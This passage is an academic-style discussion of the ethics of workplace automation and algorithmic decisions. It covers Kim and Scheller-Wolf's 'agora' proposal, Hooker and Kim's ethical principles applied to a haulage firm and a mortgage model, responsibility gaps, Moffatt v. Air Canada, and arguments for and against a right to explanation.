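Kim and Scheller-Wolf propose that firms adopt a new kind of stakeholder, distinct from employees and the local community. They call it the agora, after the public square where ancient Greeks met to trade and debate. As Falk explains, a company would bring people together to discuss how it or its brand can serve the common good. This would give the members a purpose and the company loyal "fans".

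Kim and Scheller-Wolf expect people to compete for membership. A company could reward members with branded clothing, which they might value the way sports fans value a team jersey. It might also give small shareholdings to the most productive and loyal members.

The people least likely to find a job could easily be the least likely to get a place too. Competition for places would favour people who are already confident and articulate, and the supply of places is likely to be uneven. Nike could probably fill an agora many times over, but former lorry drivers seem unlikely to want to become fans of the haulage firm that replaced them.

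Power is a bigger difficulty. If managers can ignore what the members decide, the agora is little more than a focus group. Small shareholdings would give members some votes, but large investors could outvote them. And if a company rewards loyalty, members have a reason not to say that its main product does more harm than good, though that is one of the first things a body concerned with the common good might need to say.

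Kim and Scheller-Wolf hold that an adequate solution must bring job seekers into the company's core operations and survive market competition. An agora of enthusiastic customers could well survive competition, since their loyalty is worth money. But it would bring its members into core operations only if they influenced what the company makes and how. Their contribution would then be valuable, and it would be fair to ask why the company pays them in jerseys. If their deliberation changes nothing, Wolf's theory would not count it as meaningful, because they are engaged but produce nothing of worth.

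At its best, an agora could offer company, debate and some public standing. Scheller-Wolf also lists pride and accomplishment among the things people get from work, and these often come from doing something difficult that other people need. A monthly discussion of a drinks brand is a poor source of either compared with nursing or driving a lorry across a continent.

Celentano (2023), in *Labor automation for fair cooperation*, would change the work instead of compensating people for losing it. She argues that firms should arrange automation to provide meaningful work for everyone, not only to increase efficiency. Even with a generous basic income, people would have to do the necessary tasks that machines cannot, such as some kinds of care, and society would have to share those tasks fairly. Under her approach, a hospital with robot nurses would choose the robots' tasks so that human nurses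 have better jobs. The agora is meant for people without work, whereas Celentano's proposal would be useful even if mass unemployment, which she considers uncertain, never came. However, firms that adopted it would face the same pressure from competitors whenever the more humane arrangement costs more.

### A replacement plan put to the test

To take an example that is not Hooker and Kim's, suppose a haulage firm adopts this plan: "if a machine does this job more cheaply and we can still sell the product, replace the worker." The product is deliveries, and the worker is a driver.

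Under the generalization principle, a firm that wants to replace its workers with machines must be able to believe rationally that its reasons would still hold if every firm with those reasons did the same. That depends partly on whether customers would still have money to spend. If most firms replaced their workers and nothing replaced the wages, shops would sell less and order fewer deliveries. The firm could no longer sell its product, so its plan would defeat itself. New jobs or a basic income could keep sales up, in which case the plan would pass this part of the test.

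The price of labour also matters, because displaced drivers would compete for the remaining jobs and push wages down. If a driver became cheaper than the machine, the firm's first reason for automating would disappear. This could happen with an expensive robot, but is very unlikely with software that costs less to run than a person needs to live on.

At present the firm can probably believe that both reasons would hold, because most labour economists, as Kim and Scheller-Wolf acknowledge, think technology creates more jobs than it destroys in the long run. The plan therefore passes, though it would not pass for a firm with good evidence that demand will collapse.

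A basic income makes the generalization principle easier to satisfy, because it keeps customers spending. The society that Kim and Scheller-Wolf imagine would therefore satisfy it, even though they think many of its members would struggle to find meaning. The principle rules out plans that would undermine themselves if everyone adopted them, and firms could still sell deliveries to people who had lost a sense of meaning.

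Whether dismissing the driver violates the autonomy principle depends on what she and the firm agreed. If the firm promised her five years' work and she moved house because of that, dismissing her after one year interferes with her plans and requires her informed consent. If her contract allows dismissal with a month's notice, she may have consented already. As with the nursing-home patient, that consent counts only if she understood the terms and had realistic alternatives, which she may not have had in a town with a single employer.

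A person the firm never hires is in a different position, because she can plan to drive for the firm *if* it offers her a job, and making no offer does not interfere with that plan. So neither principle gives firms a natural duty to create jobs. The principles can forbid some dismissals, and they would forbid mass replacement if it destroyed the market it relied on.

The loss of meaning could still count under Hooker and Kim's utility principle, which compares the total good expected from the remaining plans. If meaningful work is valuable in itself, the firm must weigh it against cheaper deliveries and safer roads. Sometimes the firm would then have to keep its drivers. But a firm that keeps its drivers while its rivals replace theirs may go bankrupt and save no jobs, so the principle would more often require the firm to support a rule that binds every haulier, such as a tax on automation.

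## Who answers for a decision that a company's machine makes?

When a bank replaces a loan officer with software, customers lose a person they could question or blame. Hooker and Kim worry in their chapter that this makes it easier for companies to use machines as scapegoats. Hannah Trittin-Ulbrich and Kirsten Martin describe how firms shift responsibility to an algorithm that does harm by saying "It's not us, it's them". Their commentary appears in *Technology, Megatrends and Work* (D'Cruz, Du and colleagues, 2022), which collects several commentaries on business ethics.

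There is a serious argument behind this excuse. People normally deserve blame only for what they could control or foresee. Because a learning system's behaviour comes from data, its makers may be unable to foresee what it will do in a particular case. The machine is not a suitable target for blame either, because it cannot understand what it did wrong. So nobody seems to deserve the blame, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. Martin and colleagues, citing a 2015 article by Deborah Johnson, instead use the term to mean that people abdicate responsibility for decisions as technology takes over their tasks.

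### The designer's plan

Hooker and Kim would apply ethical principles to the human designer until machines are autonomous in their sense of the word. They give the example of an ambulance whose siren is controlled by a neural network. The designer's action plan is roughly "if a network with this structure, trained in this way on these data, indicates the siren, use the siren." To test the plan, the designer has to find out what would happen if every ambulance did what the network indicated. Hooker and Kim admit this could be difficult because the network is opaque, but they still require an answer.

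This is a good reply to the argument for a responsibility gap. The designer may not have foreseen that the network would turn on the siren for a routine trip, but she decided to let it control the siren, and other people can ask for her reasons. Hooker and Kim consider the network's output a cause of the machine's behaviour, so it is not one of those reasons. A manager who says "the model said so" explains what triggered a decision, but not why anyone should act on the model's output. If he adds that the model was right in 95 per cent of similar cases, he gives a reason that an outsider can check.

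Trittin-Ulbrich and Martin argue that opacity is a design decision, because engineers have developed ways to test machine learning for ethical problems and report them. Martin and colleagues likewise hold a firm responsible for a system's decisions if its design team made the system impossible for users to check. The argument is less convincing for large neural networks, which even their makers cannot fully explain, but a bank can still decide not to use one for mortgages.

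### Hooker's case against blame

Hooker goes further in a 2018 preprint of *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, which he wrote alone. He notes that we do not prosecute parents for crimes their grown children commit, even if the parents raised them badly. If machines became autonomous, their designers might escape responsibility in the same way, which he calls a "frightening prospect".

Hooker considers responsibility for machines a "nonproblem", and his solution is to stop asking who is responsible. He argues that all behaviour has physical and social causes, and that nobody can say how far a criminal who was abused as a child is responsible for his crimes, though we can still judge the crimes to be wrong. Hooker thinks that when we want to hold people responsible, we really want to encourage ethical behaviour, and incentives can do that because behaviour has causes.

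In practice, people would repair the machine and sometimes make its designers pay, even if the designers had taken every precaution. American law already has such a rule for manufacturers, called strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product no matter how carefully the company designed it. The price of the product then includes the cost of its defects, which may lead to more rational decisions about what to make and buy.

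The joint 2019 article leaves this passage out, so the view is Hooker's alone. Still, it fits Hooker and Kim's theory better than ordinary blame does. If unethical behaviour is never autonomous action, a machine that does wrong has not acted, and a company cannot shift the blame to it. But the same reasoning would also excuse the designer and the manager. Incentives avoid this problem because they can work on anyone who responds to them.

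However, people want responsibility to do more than create incentives. Someone wronged by a company usually wants it to admit the wrong, and a payment from its insurer is not an admission.

### What people and machines would owe each other

Hooker also considers how people should treat machines if they were truly autonomous. He imagines a household robot that has not done the dishes. When its owner asks why, it replies that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic told it to stay away from water. If the owner can routinely have such conversations with it, he can rationally regard it as an agent, whether or not it has feelings. Hooker argues that people who choose to interact with a machine as an agent are rationally committed to regarding it as one, even if they say they are only playing along with a clever program.

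The owner should then not lie to the robot for convenience, lock it in a closet while he is on holiday, or throw it away when he wants a new one. If it wrecks the furniture while cleaning, he may install a fix. He may also switch it off for repair if it consents, which Hooker expects it to do because it could not carry out its duties without the repair. But Hooker doubts that people would have a duty to make machines happy, since machines are probably too different from sentient beings. The robot would also have to respect people's autonomy, so it could not take over and oppress them.

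One awkward result is that obsolete machines accumulate because nobody may destroy them. Hooker considers building machines that die, but a machine clever enough to be autonomous might also be able to repair itself.

The argument depends heavily on the owner's choice to treat the robot as an agent. A company could avoid these duties by giving its machines orders and never asking them for reasons. Hooker sees the danger in this, because people have refused to regard humans of other races or religions as agents. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that such a refusal is irrational, but Hooker is not certain that Gewirth's reasoning applies beyond humans.

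### When several people share control

Hooker and Kim's principles test one agent's plan, but several parties usually contribute to an automated decision in business. Suppose a vendor trains a model to score applicants, a bank buys it and decides how to use the scores, and a branch manager sends out the refusals. The vendor wants to sell accurate predictions, the bank wants to reduce its losses, and the manager wants to follow the bank's policy. Each plan could pass the tests even if the whole system treated applicants badly, and each party could blame the other two.

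In the ambulance case, one designer had a general plan behind the narrow instructions. Here there may be no such plan, because nobody designed the whole system. Hooker's preprint includes a principle of "joint autonomy" for cases such as throwing a bomb into a crowd without knowing whom it will hurt. The principle deals with many victims, but only one person acting.

The best way to extend the theory is probably to ask what each participant can rationally believe about the others. If the vendor knows that banks follow its scores without checking them, it cannot treat the use of those scores as the banks' concern alone. If the vendor will not tell the bank how the model works, the bank is planning to refuse people on grounds it cannot examine. Both could then fail the test, but the theory would still not determine how much each should pay.

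A court can avoid some of this difficulty by deciding who must compensate the victim and letting the companies settle the rest among themselves. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal in British Columbia did not need to know who had built the airline's chatbot. Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability* reports that Jake Moffatt booked a flight in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The chatbot suggested that customers could apply for a bereavement fare after booking. Employees later told Moffatt that the airline did not allow this, and Moffatt claimed the $880 difference in fare.

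Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024, the tribunal interpreted this as a suggestion that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission" (quoted in Sookman, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

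The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*. Lenczner Slaght (2024), a Canadian law firm, notes that apparently nobody gave evidence about who had designed or programmed the chatbot.

Existing law was therefore adequate for a simple case of scapegoating, in which the customer could easily see the mistake. But Moffatt won because the airline had been careless, so a more careful airline might have avoided paying. Under strict liability, the airline would have had to pay even if it had been careful.

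The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies strict liability to software, including AI. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A court can presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not have helped Moffatt and will not help someone whose mortgage application a machine wrongly refuses.

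### An automated mortgage refusal

Suppose that, to avoid losses, a lender has the rule "if the model puts an applicant's chance of default above 5 per cent, refuse the loan". This example is not Hooker and Kim's.

Under the method of Kim and colleagues, the generalization principle gives roughly the test proposition that the scores would still identify risky borrowers if every lender with the same reason used them this way. This is probably true if the model relies on income and debt, because applicants cannot easily change either. But the model might have learned instead that reliable borrowers tend to have a certain savings account. If every lender used that clue, applicants would all open the account, and having one would no longer predict repayment.

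The refusal itself does not interfere with the applicant's plan, which was to buy a house if a bank lent her the money. But she may also have planned to share her bank records only if the lender used them to check her income. If the model also used them to draw conclusions from her shopping, the lender interfered with that plan and needed her informed consent. Someone must know which data affected the score to tell whether this happened.

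The utility principle requires an estimate of how many of the people the model refuses would have repaid. The lender can count defaults among its borrowers without looking inside the model, but it cannot see whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them as an experiment.

Opacity therefore doesn't make the rule unethical, but it can prevent the lender from finding out whether the rule is ethical. Under the 2021 formula, a lender that knows nothing about its model has little reason to deny that the plan could work if every lender adopted it, so the plan might pass because of the lender's ignorance. Hooker and Kim's demand that designers investigate what a network would do is a better rule, and the formula needs it as a supplement.

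### What the lender owes the applicant

Hooker and Kim's question about dignity also applies to the refused applicant. In the Kantian tradition, respecting people's dignity means treating them as beings who act for reasons. If the applicant gets no explanation, she cannot challenge the lender's reasons or sensibly revise her plans.

Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, argue that companies owe people explanations of the decisions their algorithms make. They discuss Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, who applied for an Apple Card in 2019. Her husband got a credit limit twenty times hers, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was better. A customer service representative blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner, said it did not base decisions on gender. But an algorithm can disadvantage women without using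 gender as an input, because other data can correlate with gender.

Kim and Routledge start from informed consent. Companies ask people to agree to the use of their data, but a learning system may use the data in ways nobody can describe in advance. Consent therefore has to include trust that the company will behave properly when something unforeseen happens. By asking for consent, the company invites that trust, much as someone does by making a promise. Reasonable trust needs evidence, and Kim and Routledge think a company provides some by being ready to explain itself afterwards.

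They derive two rights from this. People an algorithm has harmed or wronged have a right to a *remedial explanation* of what happened and why, so they can find out who must put it right. Kim and Routledge add that a genuine apology includes an explanation, and that blaming the algorithm is no substitute. Anyone whose data the company uses also has a right to an *updating explanation*, which helps them decide whether to keep trusting the company. A refused applicant may need an updating explanation first, because she often cannot tell whether the lender has wronged her.

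Kim and Routledge show what an explanation could contain with a simple model that adds up an applicant's characteristics:

y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here y is the score, each x is one of the applicant's characteristics compared with the average, and each β is that characteristic's weight in the model. A general explanation lists the largest weights, while an explanation of one decision lists the largest products of β and x. Suppose income has a weight of 0.6 and the applicant's income is slightly above average, at 0.2. This adds 0.12 to her score. Length of credit history has a weight of 0.3, but her history is very short, at −2, so it subtracts 0.6. Her credit history therefore affected her score more than her income did, even though income has twice the weight.

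A neural network has no such list, because the effect of each input depends on all the others. Kim and Routledge admit that researchers have not agreed on what makes a good explanation of such a system. They say a company could rationally choose a less accurate model because it is easier to explain. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act already requires lenders to give customers reasons for their decisions.

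Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that such reasons are enough. If a lender tells an applicant that her short loan history counted against her, she still does not know whether loan history matters because it indicates responsible borrowing or because it correlates with wealth, which would be less fair. Taylor thinks asking a machine for its reasons is a mistake, like asking a cloud why it rained. At most, the machine has the company's reasons "by proxy", and companies often keep those secret. Taylor also objects that a right to explanation would require far more openness than anyone demanded of bank managers. She would instead judge automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich.

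Hooker and Kim would agree with Taylor about the machine, but on their theory the applicant should ask the lender, which chose to use the model. The lender can say why loan history matters, or admit that it knows only that loan history predicts default. If secrecy is the obstacle, the lender could explain itself to a regulator. Kim and Routledge similarly propose giving a government body a right to explanation, and compare it to the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines.

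In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases people have no such right, because an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain or not the best way to protect them. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision about an individual, but think these cases are too rare to support a right.

Checking outcomes could show that a bank refuses women more often than men with similar finances, which a single applicant could hardly discover. But it would not reveal that the bank refused one woman because her file contained someone else's unpaid debt. Such errors may be rare, but she needs a way to find them. The lender could show her, at little cost, the data it held about her and, where the model allows it, the main factors in the decision. The case for disclosure is weaker for people whose data only helped train the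 model. Kim and Routledge would give them updates too, but concede that one entry among a billion has a negligible effect on the result.
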